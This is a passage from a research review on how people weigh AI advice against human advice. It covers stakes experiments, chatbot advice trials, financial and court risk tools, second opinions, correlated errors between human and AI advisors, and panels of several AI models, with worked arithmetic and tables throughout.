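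Neither the students nor any patients faced these consequences, however. Choosing the experts cost the students 40 cents on average, whether the service was reading scans or picking recipes. Some may have given up the 40 cents to express the view that a person should read scans or assess criminal cases. The students were also deciding for imaginary customers rather than choosing an advisor for themselves.

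The experiment mainly varied how serious a mistake would be. It also varied how reversible the mistake was, since a death or a prison sentence is harder to undo than a bad date. Dating was the most personal service, but only a quarter of students wanted humans to do the matching. In an earlier survey, dating and relationships was the topic on which people most wanted human advice. The results may differ because these students were running the agency rather than looking for a partner, and knew that the algorithm was better.

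The six services also differed in ways other than seriousness. Computers have forecast the weather for decades, while driverless cars are newer, and students may have doubted that the algorithm was better at driving. When the researchers regrouped the services by how established the technology was, 47% of students chose humans for the less established ones and 32% for the rest, a gap that just missed statistical significance. Students were also about 4 percentage points less likely to choose the algorithm for each extra point of seriousness they gave a service. Because they rated some services as more serious than others, these ratings don't remove the other differences between services, although the researchers argue that the result holds regardless of them. A better test would compare, for example, MRI scans for a possible tumour with MRI scans for a sprained knee.

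Earlier findings conflict too. Filiz and colleagues cite a study by Renier and colleagues in which aversion to algorithms did not depend on how serious the consequences of an algorithm's mistake were. The mistakes included wrongly denying someone a job or a loan.

### Paying people to be right

Other researchers have raised the stakes by putting some of the participants' own money at risk. Johnson (*Raising the Stakes*, 2025) asked 52 people to diagnose an invented bone disease in virtual creatures built from blocks. They judged 40 "X-rays" alone, then again with advice from an AI system that was right on 28 of them. For the low-stakes group, the disease was mild and a £1.50 bonus shrank if accuracy fell below 75%. For the high-stakes group, the disease was life-threatening, the treatment was invasive, and a £4.50 bonus shrank if accuracy fell below 90%.

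With the AI system's advice, the high-stakes group spent longer on each diagnosis than the low-stakes group but was no more accurate, and it gave the wrong diagnosis more often when the AI system was wrong. When participants had been right on their own and then received wrong advice from the AI system, the median participant kept the right answer 42% of the time in the low-stakes group and 33% of the time in the high-stakes group. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

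Thinking for longer seemed to help only when little was at stake. In the low-stakes group, people who took more time over a case were more likely to stick with a correct first answer. Johnson reports that in the high-stakes group, the longer people took, the more likely they were to accept wrong advice. But the estimates suggest that time made no difference in that group, because the two odds ratios (3.09 for time, and 0.32 for how high stakes changed its effect) multiply to about 1.

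It is also unclear how much the stakes differed for the participants. Both groups' median rating of the task's importance was 5 out of 5, so the low-stakes group may have cared about a mild disease and a smaller bonus as much as the high-stakes group cared about a serious disease and a larger one.

Marcoccia and colleagues found that people relied on AI less in a film quiz when money was at stake. When each answer could win or lose them 10 cents, people asked for the AI's advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, down from 5.3 without payment. In the last experiment, where the AI's answer appeared whether or not people wanted it, payment raised the share of correct answers from 7% to 14%. Since the AI was nearly always wrong, people must have followed it less. Shaw and Nave's participants also rejected more wrong answers when they had both payment and feedback.

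One difference is that people in the film quiz could say "I don't know", while Johnson's participants had to make a diagnosis every time. Someone who is afraid of being wrong may prefer not to answer, and may turn to the AI when they have to. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, it would matter for a patient who can't put off choosing a treatment. But these experiments involved pennies or a few pounds, and any effect could be different when people could lose their health or savings.

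### What people did after asking a chatbot

The largest study of what people do with a chatbot's advice on their own problems is *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The researchers recruited 2,302 people broadly representative of the UK population. Each chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered questions about it. Most then spent 20 minutes discussing a problem in that area with GPT-4o, while a randomly chosen control group discussed a hobby or interest.

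The researchers used eight versions of the advice chatbot, varying whether its instructions stressed safety, called for specific actions, or included personal information, such as the participant's age, questionnaire scores and answers about the problem. Two to three weeks later, 95% of participants reported whether they had followed the advice.

Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Giving the chatbot personal information raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. The instructions about safety and specific actions had no reliable effect.

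The control group's figure is high for a chat about hobbies. Some people may have said yes because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it, and a suggestion to try a new recipe or running route is easy to follow. The chatbot also gave more advice to people who discussed a problem, so the 16-point gap between the groups doesn't measure how stakes affect reliance.

Luettgau and colleagues also looked at the severity of each participant's problem, combining the participant's own rating with one from an AI model that read the conversation. People were most likely to follow advice on moderately severe problems. They were least likely to follow it on the most severe problems, though 62% still said they had.

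The researchers used a model to identify the main recommendation in each conversation and rate how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take. They combined these ratings into one score for the stakes of the advice itself and found no reliable link between that score and whether people followed the advice. The estimate suggested that people followed higher-stakes advice slightly less often, but the margin of error just included zero. More than 60% of people still reported following high-stakes advice.

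The severity of the problem and the stakes of the advice were only weakly correlated (0.18), since a chatbot can respond to a serious problem with low-stakes advice. For example, it might suggest that someone in a failing marriage set aside an evening to talk, which is much less risky than filing for divorce.

Luettgau and colleagues conclude that people don't adjust their reliance to the stakes, which they see as a safety concern, but their evidence supports a weaker claim. For ethical reasons, they didn't assign anyone a severe problem or high-stakes advice, so people who received such advice may have differed from the rest in how motivated they were or how they talked to the chatbot. The combined score doesn't distinguish costly advice from advice that is hard to reverse. It also counts time, although a risky step such as resigning can take less time than a safe one such as rewriting a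 CV. The researchers note that most participants asked about fairly low-stakes issues, so the finding may not extend to life-changing decisions.

Following high-stakes AI advice isn't necessarily a mistake. If a chatbot tells someone with chest pain to see a doctor and they go, they have followed AI advice and also got a human second opinion. People in the study also had fairly good reason to follow the advice they saw. The researchers had a separate model screen every reply and replaced any it flagged as potentially harmful. On later review, they judged that only 0.09% of replies might have contained harmful advice.

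The trial also relied on participants' own reports, and nobody checked whether they had changed jobs or visited a doctor. It had no human advisors, so it cannot show whether a friend or a professional would have achieved more or less than 75.6% with the same people.

The advice also did not clearly improve people's lives. Immediately after the chat, people who had discussed a problem reported lower well-being than those who had discussed a hobby, but the groups no longer differed by the follow-up. People who followed advice about a problem reported larger gains than those who didn't, but the same was true of advice about a hobby.

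### Financial advice

Finance is a useful test because mistakes are often costly but the subject can be fairly impersonal. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review of research on AI advisors, cites a study in which people said they preferred a human expert to AI for financial recommendations, and that preference was even stronger for healthcare. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, tried to find out how much of this preference comes from the label and how much from how the advice is written.

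The researchers gave 285 US adults short stories about people facing financial decisions, each with a piece of advice. The advice came in three styles, but the facts, figures and recommendation stayed the same. The AI style was neutral and analytical, the expert style sounded like a financial planner, and the peer style was informal and drew on personal experience. Some participants saw correct labels, some saw wrong ones and some saw none.

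Participants rated the expert style above the AI style on nine of ten measures, including how comfortable they would feel following the advice (d = 0.23). At that effect size, a randomly chosen rating of the expert style would be higher than one of the AI style about 56% of the time. The expert style also scored significantly higher than the peer style for trust and comfort in following the advice, but not for readability.

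Participants preferred the expert style even when there were no labels, so the label was not the main cause. In the group without labels, the largest gap was in how well the advice seemed to fit the person's situation (d = 0.60), even though all three versions recommended the same thing. Labels still had some effect, since in an exploratory comparison AI-style advice scored higher for fit and overall quality with an expert label than without a label. A real chatbot can write like a financial planner if asked.

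The stories ranged from buying travel insurance to paying for graduate school. Kapadia and colleagues did not design the study to estimate the effect of stakes. The high-stakes decisions were both larger and harder to reverse, so the study could not have separated the effect of size from that of reversibility. Participants also only read about other people's financial decisions and rated what they would do in their place.

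People use AI for financial advice despite a mild preference for experts. Two thirds of the participants had already used it for their own finances. According to MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026), more than half of adults in the United States and Britain have asked AI for financial advice, which is probably more than consult a human advisor. Price is one likely reason, since people who can't afford a financial planner can't choose one over a chatbot.

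Relying on AI for these decisions may often be sensible. MIT Sloan describes simulations by Taha Choukhmane and colleagues in which virtual people followed advice from ChatGPT and Gemini from age 22 to 90. Their saving and investing came closer to the recommendations of standard economic models than real people's does. But with income and investment returns held constant, questions written by people who knew less about finance led to nearly $50,000 less wealth at age 60 than questions written by people who knew more.

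### Court decisions

Judges in many American courts see a computer-generated estimate of the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. A mistake can put a harmless person in jail or release someone who goes on to hurt others. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on how these estimates affect bail, sentencing and parole decisions and found modest effects at most.

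The best evidence comes from a randomised trial, with 1,891 cases, of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that advises judges on whether to detain or release people. Judges who saw its recommendations followed them 70% of the time. But they did not differ significantly from judges without the tool in how often they wrongly detained or wrongly released people, as measured by reoffending.

Judges would often agree with the tool even without seeing its advice, so a figure of 70% does not by itself show heavy reliance. If a judge and a tool each independently favoured release in 80% of cases, they would agree in 68% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). How often people follow advice shows its influence only when compared with how often they would have made the same choice without it.

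Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe an analysis of 22 less rigorous studies, which found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending after courts adopted risk tools. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. In Virginia, a sentencing tool's influence declined over time, whereas it would have grown if judges had been gradually handing over their decisions to it.

Judges often overrule these tools, but this isn't always a mistake. In the randomised trial, the tool's recommendations alone would have produced more errors than the judges' decisions alone. A study of 62 judges found that some did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of details it did not have, such as aggravating circumstances. Others did worse and were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little.

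The review does not show that high stakes make judges cautious about AI. None of the studies compared serious cases with trivial ones, and judges have other reasons to depart from a risk estimate, including evidence from the hearing and, at sentencing, the punishment they think a crime deserves. Most of the tools are also simple statistical formulas that produce a score, so a judge can't discuss a case with them the way a patient can discuss an operation with a chatbot.

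### Personal decisions in real conversations

Evidence about personal decisions comes from conversations people chose to have. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. An AI model rated how far each user was handing over judgements or actions that ought to depend on their own values. The researchers call this "disempowerment potential" because they usually couldn't tell whether the user had acted against those values.

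Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

| What the user hands over | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value judgements, such as whether a partner is in the wrong | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Decisions and actions, such as what to write to that partner | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

In a mild case, a user might ask the chatbot whether to send a message now but clearly make the decision themselves. In a severe case, the user relies on the chatbot for many decisions in different parts of life, or says they trust only its moral guidance.

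About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with about 5% of those about health and fewer than 1% of those about software. These figures also include a third category, in which the chatbot may distort the user's beliefs about the facts. Software questions rarely depend on the user's values, so the definition explains some of the difference.

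Users typically asked for this help, wanting to know whether they were wrong, what they should do or exactly what to write. They seldom objected to the answer, though they did so more often over actions than over moral judgements. In about 50 cases, users sent messages that the chatbot had drafted or coached them on, and many regretted it. Some said that the message didn't sound like them or that they should have trusted their intuition. Sharma and colleagues think they missed other cases, because people who regret a message may never return to tell the chatbot.

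Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential, but less often than usual when there were signs that they had acted on the chatbot's judgement or script against their own values. A user's satisfaction at the end of a chat is therefore weak evidence that the advice suited them.

These conversations show that some people let AI make very personal decisions, but they don't show that people rely on AI more when a decision is personal. People who would never discuss a marriage with a chatbot are missing from the data. The researchers couldn't see whether users had also asked a friend, or how often friends dictate such messages.

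### Reluctance beforehand and compliance afterwards

People can prefer a human's advice on serious decisions and still follow a chatbot's when no human is available. The students in the German experiment could consult a human expert at no extra cost, while participants in the British trial had only the chatbot. A patient who would rather ask a doctor about an operation may face a six-week wait and act on what a chatbot tells her that evening.

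Reluctance may also affect which problems people bring to AI. Participants in the British trial chose what to discuss, so a person who didn't want a chatbot's help with a serious illness could have asked about sleep instead. If they took the advice about sleep, they would appear in the results as someone who followed AI advice. Reluctance could also go unrecorded within a single decision if people follow the small, reversible suggestions but take the final choice to someone else.

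A chatbot may adapt its suggestions to the user during a conversation, as the one in the donation experiment seemed to, and this can make its advice easier to follow. Following a recommendation requires little trust if it is close to what the person already planned. The British trial recorded whether people followed the advice but did not measure what they would have done without it.

Researchers have tested only some of the possible explanations. The German experiment counts against the idea that people avoid algorithms simply because they aren't thinking carefully, since aversion should then have fallen when the decision was more serious, and it did not. The British trial tested personal information by random assignment and found an effect too small to explain most of the compliance. Kapadia and colleagues showed that writing style contributes to the preference for experts even when nobody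 knows the source.

Caution may make people reluctant to rely on AI when the stakes are high. In experiments by van Maanen and colleagues, people judging X-rays were more cautious with AI advice than with human advice, and in the second experiment they also agreed with it less on difficult cases. The researchers note that people generally become more cautious when they have more to gain or lose, but they did not vary the stakes. Johnson suggests that pressure may instead push people toward AI because it lets them share responsibility for a mistake, but did not measure whether participants felt less responsible.

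None of these studies tested whether people follow AI on serious matters because they can't easily reach a human. Researchers could test this by giving an AI recommendation to people facing the same kind of decision, offering a randomly chosen half of them a free appointment with a professional soon afterward, and recording what everyone finally does.

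## What a human second opinion does when shown beside an AI recommendation

The closest study to that experiment so far used film reviews instead of serious decisions, and strangers instead of professionals. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, showed people an AI recommendation either alone or beside another person's answer. People who saw the second opinion followed the AI less often both when it was wrong and when it was right, so their decisions were no more accurate overall.

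### Second opinions on film reviews

In all three experiments by Lu and colleagues, participants judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. Each reviewer's star rating determined the correct answer. An AI model's answer appeared beside every review and was right for 15 of the 20. To collect second opinions, the researchers had first asked 34 online workers to judge the same reviews without seeing the AI's answers. They then picked the three workers who agreed with the AI most often, three who agreed about half the time, and the three who agreed least.

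The first experiment randomly assigned 428 people to see the AI's answer alone or beside an answer from one of these groups. We can calculate the workers' accuracy, and the AI's accuracy when they disagreed with it, from how often they agreed with the AI when it was right and when it was wrong.

| Workers giving the second opinion | Agreed with the AI | Were right | AI was right when they disagreed | Fall in over-reliance (d) | Rise in under-reliance (d) |
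|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 77% | 72% | 57% | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Medium agreement | 51% | 52% | 73% | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Low agreement | 30% | 42% | 74% | 0.44 | 0.22 |

These are the broad versions of over-reliance and under-reliance, because participants saw the AI's answer before giving one of their own.

With the high-agreement workers, over-reliance fell by about 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by about six. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the reviews and right on the rest, so the fall in over-reliance adds 3.0 points to overall accuracy and the rise in under-reliance takes away about 4.6. The experiment could not distinguish a net loss this small from no change, and accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups. If people reacted in the same way to a different AI, the second opinion would improve accuracy only if that AI was right less than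 about two thirds of the time.

People reacted to a dissenting worker almost as strongly when the AI was right as when it was wrong. Under the team's statistical model, a high-agreement worker's dissent lowered a typical participant's chance of following the AI from 87% to 67% when the AI was right, and from 79% to 55% when it was wrong. A worker's agreement did not make people follow the AI more, and when the AI was wrong, it made them follow the AI less.

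Lu and colleagues suggest that people may have used the overall rate of agreement as a rough guide to the AI's quality. It would have been a poor guide here, because the medium-agreement workers did hardly better than guessing and the low-agreement workers did worse, so their frequent disagreement with the AI mostly reflected their own mistakes. People who saw these workers' answers also took longer over each review. Compared with people who saw only the AI's answer, those shown low-agreement opinions became more confident in the decisions they got right.

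The second experiment, with 516 people, tested whether the source of the second opinion mattered. Some participants read that it came from another worker, and others that it came from a second AI model trained with a different algorithm. The label had no significant effect on over-reliance, under-reliance or accuracy. Under both labels, people under-relied on the first AI more than did a comparison group without a second opinion.

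This time there was also some evidence of harm. Accuracy was significantly lower than in the comparison group in two of the four conditions: high-agreement opinions labelled as AI, and low-agreement opinions labelled as human. There is no obvious reason for harm in those two conditions in particular, so chance may have played a part.

A worker wrote every opinion, including those labelled as AI, so the experiment can't show how people would respond to a real second AI that made different mistakes. The human label also referred to an anonymous peer rather than an expert. People treated experts very differently from peers in the weight-of-advice experiments, so a patient might well take an oncologist's disagreement more seriously than a second chatbot's.

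### Asking for a second opinion

In the third experiment, with 336 people, those offered a second opinion had to press a button to see it. Only 31 people (34%) in the high-agreement group and 44 (39%) in the low-agreement group ever pressed it. Compared with people who had no button, both groups under-relied on the AI more but did not differ significantly in over-reliance or accuracy.

The results looked better for the 31 people who had asked for a high-agreement opinion. Lu and colleagues matched each of them with someone who had no button but was similar in age, education, programming knowledge and other recorded characteristics. The people who asked followed 47% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 61% for their matches, and did not reject significantly more of its right answers. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for their matches, but this difference was not statistically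 significant. The 44 people who asked for a low-agreement opinion also followed fewer wrong answers but rejected more right ones.

These comparisons have a self-selection problem. The researchers randomly assigned who had the button, but participants decided whether to press it. Those who pressed it had less education and less programming knowledge than those who didn't, and they may also have differed in unrecorded ways, such as how much they doubted the AI. A doubtful person might reject more of its wrong answers even without a second opinion. Matching can't correct for this, because nobody knows which people in the group without a button would have pressed it.

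The small sample is a further reason for caution. With 31 people, under-reliance could have risen without the increase reaching statistical significance, and it did rise in the high-agreement group as a whole. People in that group who used the button asked about reviews the AI had got wrong only slightly more often than reviews it had got right (51% against 47%). That four-point difference is too small to explain much of the 14-point gap in over-reliance.

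The AI was a version of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and the researchers deliberately kept its accuracy modest so that it would make enough mistakes to study. Current chatbots would get most of these reviews right. Participants spent an average of only five to eight seconds on each review, although a review of nearly 300 words takes about a minute to read. Most of them can't have had much of a view of their own when the two advisors disagreed, unlike a patient who has been thinking about an operation for weeks. Later experiments with newer language models have mostly shown people several AI opinions instead of an AI opinion beside a human one.

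### What a disagreement says about who is right

Simple arithmetic explains why the second opinions did so little for accuracy. Suppose that an AI is right about a yes-or-no question 75% of the time and a human 70% of the time, and that their errors are independent. In 100 cases, the average results would be:

| | Human right | Human wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 52.5 | 22.5 |
| AI wrong | 17.5 | 7.5 |

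The AI and the human disagree in 40 cases, and the AI is right in 22.5 (56%) of them. Someone who follows the AI whenever the two disagree will be right 75% of the time overall, compared with 70% for someone who always sides with the human and 72.5% for someone who tosses a coin. Siding with a dissenter therefore helps on average only if the dissenter is the more accurate advisor. The high-agreement workers were close to this example. They were right 72% of the time, and the AI was right in 57% of their disagreements.

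A person who could always tell which advisor was right would be right 92.5% of the time, so a less accurate second advisor can still be very useful. But to benefit, the decision-maker needs some way to settle disagreements, such as a third opinion or knowledge of the case. Her own judgement may be enough. If she is right 65% of the time, independently of both advisors, and goes with the majority of the three, her accuracy rises to 78.5%. This only works if she forms her view before she sees theirs.

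Real disagreements are also hard to settle. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared the most common answer among three people with a Sonnet model's answer. The people's answer was right on 62.5% of items and the model's on 65.3%. Only the people were right on 12.7% of items, and only the model on 15.5%, so always picking the right source would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. The methods tried for choosing between the answers were little more accurate than the better source alone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) likewise reports that people could correct the AI in relatively few cases, and that the challenge was to identify them.

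An AI system's stated confidence may not help either. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced players competed in quiz tournaments, working in teams with AI systems built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When a team and an AI system disagreed, using the system's confidence to decide who was right did little better than chance. One system was 93% confident that carbon lies midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, but the correct answer is nitrogen.

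### When a human veto is worth having

A person can also use a second opinion as a veto, going ahead with a plan the AI recommends only if a human approves it too. This can be worthwhile even when the human is usually wrong to object, because going ahead with a bad plan can do much more harm than dropping a good one.

Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time and the human 80% of the time, again with independent errors. They disagree in 23% of cases, and the AI is right in 83% of those. Out of 1,000 plans, half of them good and half bad, the AI approves 475 good plans and 25 bad ones. The human then vetoes 95 of those good plans and 20 of the bad ones, or 4.75 good plans for each bad one. The veto therefore helps only if going ahead with a bad plan is at least about five times as harmful as giving up a good one.

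House buying can easily meet this condition. A buyer who wrongly walks away from a good house loses some time and perhaps a survey fee, but she may lose much of what she paid if she ignores serious subsidence. A surveyor's veto could therefore be worth having even if most of the surveyor's objections were mistaken. But for some cancers, refusing a treatment that would have worked is as bad as accepting one that does harm, so a patient who let a doctor less accurate than the AI veto its recommendation would do worse on average.

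The cost threshold also depends on how common bad plans are, as the table shows for the same two advisors:

| Good plans per 1,000 | Good plans vetoed | Bad plans vetoed | How many times costlier a bad plan must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 38 | 32 | 1.2 |
| 500 | 95 | 20 | 4.75 |
| 800 | 152 | 8 | 19 |

Whether a human should have the last word depends on how many of the plans that reach the AI are sensible, as well as on how accurate the advisors are. If most plans are sensible, nearly all of the human's objections will be false alarms. A human veto is worth having when most plans are bad, even if blocking a good plan and approving a bad one do nearly the same harm.

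### Mistakes that both advisors make

These calculations assume the AI and the human make errors independently, but both are likely to struggle with the same difficult cases. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* measured this overlap as a correlation, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they always fall on the same items. The correlation was 0.41 between people and a model, and 0.60 between two models, Sonnet and Gemini. The high-agreement workers' errors also had a correlation of about 0.41 with the AI's, though Lu and colleagues had selected these workers for their agreement with the AI.

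A correlation of 0.41 would greatly change the earlier example of an AI that is right 75% of the time and a human who is right 70% of the time:

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.41 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which they disagree | 40% | 24% |
| AI right when they disagree | 56% | 61% |
| Both right when they agree | 87.5% | 80% |
| AI mistakes on which the human is right | 70% | 37% |

In the example where the AI is right 95% of the time and the human 80%, with equal numbers of good and bad plans, suppose their errors have a correlation of only 0.2. The human is as accurate overall as when the errors are independent, but gives the right answer on only about half as many of the AI's mistakes. Agreement between the two is also less reassuring. Letting the human veto plans the AI approves is harder to justify, because a bad plan would have to do 7.6 times as much harm as losing a good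 one, up from 4.75 times.

People may take a low rate of disagreement as a sign that both advisors are good. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the formula that would justify this. If two equally accurate advisors make independent errors and disagree in a share δ of yes-or-no cases, each is right in this share of cases:

½ × (1 + √(1 − 2δ))

If two advisors make independent errors and disagree 10% of the time, each would be right about 95% of the time. If their errors had a correlation of 0.73, they would disagree just as rarely, but each would be right only 75% of the time. Telling these situations apart requires checking the advisors' answers against what happened, because the rate of disagreement is the same in both.

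Shared errors matter for numerical estimates as well. The formula from Bednarik and Schultze for the best weights on two estimates assumes independent errors. With a correlation of ρ between the errors, the best weight on the human's estimate is

(a² − ρah) / (a² + h² − 2ρah)

where a and h are the typical sizes (standard deviations) of the AI's and the human's errors. Say that an AI system's house valuations have an error spread of $10,000 and a surveyor's $15,000, with neither tending to value houses too high or too low:

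| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the surveyor | Error spread with the best weight | Error spread with a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | $8,300 | $9,000 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | $9,300 | $10,200 |
| 0.6 | 0.07 | $9,970 | $11,200 |

If the surveyor's errors are independent of the AI system's, the surveyor's estimate should get nearly a third of the weight, and the combined estimate is clearly better than the AI system's alone. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the surveyor's estimate should get almost no weight, and including it reduces the error by only about $30. A plain average would then be worse than the AI system's estimate alone.

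A buyer who wrongly assumes that the errors are independent would still give the surveyor a weight of 0.31. At a correlation of 0.6, her error spread would be about $10,400, but she would think it was $8,300. The second opinion would make her valuation slightly less accurate while making her more confident in it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a similar mistake, which it calls correlation neglect, in which a person treats her own information and the AI's as independent and so counts the overlap twice. It cites several earlier experiments that found people doing this.

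How far human and AI errors overlap depends on the task. In real forecasting data, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found a positive correlation between people's errors and language models' errors. The correlation was quite strong for ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and weaker in a second set of studies. Prompting the models to correct for human errors, argue against the obvious answer or draw on different information mostly failed to produce errors that offset people's.

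By contrast, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* found almost no overlap in one task, spotting hidden threats. Every case that the AI got right and people got wrong was a technical threat, such as a suspicious link disguised as an educational resource. The results suggested having the AI check for technical threats and people check for social manipulation.

A surveyor who visits the house gives a more useful second opinion than one who values it from the same listing and sales records as the AI system, even if both surveyors are equally accurate in general. The one who uses only the records is more likely to repeat the AI system's mistakes.

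### How people handle conflicting advisors

Researchers studied conflicting human advisors long before they studied AI advice. *More Isn't Always Better* reviews this work and finds that several advisors can make decisions more accurate, particularly when their errors are independent and partly cancel out. But people like to pick which advisor to believe, and they rarely do better than if they had averaged the advisors' opinions. Disagreement between advisors can stop people from trusting one advisor blindly, but it can also confuse them. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Budescu and others in which people became less confident in a combined judgement as the advisors' opinions diverged.

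Losing confidence when advisors disagree is sensible if the disagreement is a sign that the question is hard. But an error that all the advisors share won't make them disagree. If two valuers both miss subsidence in a house, they will give similar figures, and the buyer will feel surer than she should.

Conflicting estimates can be very useful when the advisors are wrong in opposite directions. In some later rounds of the city-manager game, Liu and Sinchaisri set the two AI recommendations equally far above and below the true figure. On average, participants' final forecasts were more accurate than with unadjusted advice, although some error remained. The weights from earlier rounds show how this could happen. Suppose the true figure is 500, the city's system says 600, the personal assistant says 400 and a participant's first forecast is 440. With weights of 0.35 on the participant's own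 forecast, 0.37 on the city's system and 0.28 on the personal assistant, the final forecast would be 488, which is off by 12, compared with 60 for the participant's first forecast and 100 for each advisor.

In those earlier rounds, the second AI recommendation seemed to reduce the weight participants gave the first one, but not the weight they gave their own forecasts. Under Liu and Sinchaisri's model, both weights should have fallen by the same proportion, leaving only 0.25 for a participant's own forecast. The pattern resembles the film-review results, in which a second opinion mainly reduced the first advisor's influence.

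A person can't average a yes and a no, or two different answers to a quiz question. Each team in the quiz tournaments agreed on an answer and then saw answers from two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation. When one AI teammate agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other suggested the correct one, the team rejected the correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. But the players couldn't know which AI teammate was right, and agreement between two of three sources is normally a reason to keep an answer.

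The teams still did better with the AI systems than either did alone, and the share of wrong answers fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question made teams 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. The players were experts, and the organisers had chosen questions on which people and AI systems would have different strengths. Even so, the results support Lu and colleagues' suggestion that people may need an advisor's reasons to judge which side of a disagreement is right. Participants in their study saw only "positive" or "negative" as the second opinion. A house buyer, for example, can better judge a surveyor's advice not to buy if the surveyor points to a crack in the back wall that she can check.

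### Panels of several AI systems

*More Isn't Always Better* tested what happens when the additional opinions also come from AI. In the main study, 260 people each made 50 predictions on one of three questions: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater would want to meet a partner again. They gave a first answer, saw predictions from one, three or five AI models, and then gave a final answer. The models were simple decision trees, each right on exactly 70% of the cases, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations.

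Three models were better than one for two of the tasks. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% for income, and median accuracy from 64% to 68% for dating. Accuracy did not improve significantly for reoffending. Five models were not significantly better than one for any task.

How the panel split helps explain why the larger panel added so little. The table shows how often people switched from their own answer to the one most models supported. The last row shows the probability that the majority would be right if the models' errors were independent and right and wrong answers were otherwise equally likely.

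| Task | One model | Five, unanimous | Five, split 4–1 | Five, split 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54% | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 33% | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 43% | 65% | 42% | 28% |
| Chance that the majority is right | 70% | 99% | 93% | 70% |

If advisors are equally accurate and independent, each dissenter cancels one supporter, so a 3–2 majority is as reliable as a single model. But people followed the 3–2 majority much less often. They also became less confident, and their final answers were not significantly more accurate than their first. The researchers think the near-even split confused people and overloaded them with information. People seem to have given the two visible dissenters too much weight. The comparison is approximate because different people saw the single model, and because the five models had learned from the same data and so probably shared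 some errors.

A single dissenter also halved or nearly halved the share of people who switched in the reoffending task. Whether this is good depends on who is right, as it did with the film reviews. In the income task with three models, people kept a correct first answer against a wrong majority 60% of the time when one model dissented, but 21% of the time when all three were wrong. When their first answer was wrong and the majority was right, they switched 46% of the time with a dissenter, compared with 90% without one.

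The researchers also gave 88 new participants three models with human names, photographs of faces and a conversational style. Their accuracy and reliance did not differ from those of people who saw the plain version.

### Agreement that proves nothing

A single AI system can also give several opinions. Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars but were not car dealers whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable. Everyone saw an overall recommendation from GPT-5.1. Half of them also saw two separate assessments by the same model, one based on the photographs and the other on specifications such as mileage and age. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall recommendation was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed, which meant that agreement made the recommendation no more likely to be right.

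| | Recommendation alone | With the two assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments agreed: followed correct advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Assessments agreed: rejected wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Assessments disagreed: followed correct advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Assessments disagreed: rejected wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

When the second opinion agreed with the model, people treated this as confirmation and caught fewer of the model's mistakes. Their accuracy on those cars still rose by 3.8 percentage points, because the advice was usually right and they followed it more. Across all the cars, the increase was smaller and not statistically significant. Adding written explanations to the assessments did not make people significantly better at rejecting wrong advice.

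Disagreement had no effect, although in the film-review experiments a dissenting opinion had made people much less likely to follow the AI. One possible reason is that participants saw two verdicts against one, whereas Lu and colleagues' participants saw one against one. With only two possible answers, one of the conflicting assessments always matched the overall recommendation. People may also take an outside advisor's dissent more seriously than a conflict within a single system. Mishra and colleagues point out that their participants had no feedback and no explanation of what a disagreement meant, so they had little reason to treat it as a warning.

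Both assessments came from the same system, so the participants could perhaps have been more suspicious of the agreement. But Mishra and colleagues cite research in which people treated agreement between dependent sources as independent support, even after being told that only independent support should count. A patient who asks one chatbot about her scan and then, in a new chat, about her symptoms may feel that she has two opinions in favour of an operation, but if the model has learned something wrong about her condition, both answers will probably contain the same mistake.

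## Whether human reviewers catch wrong AI recommendations

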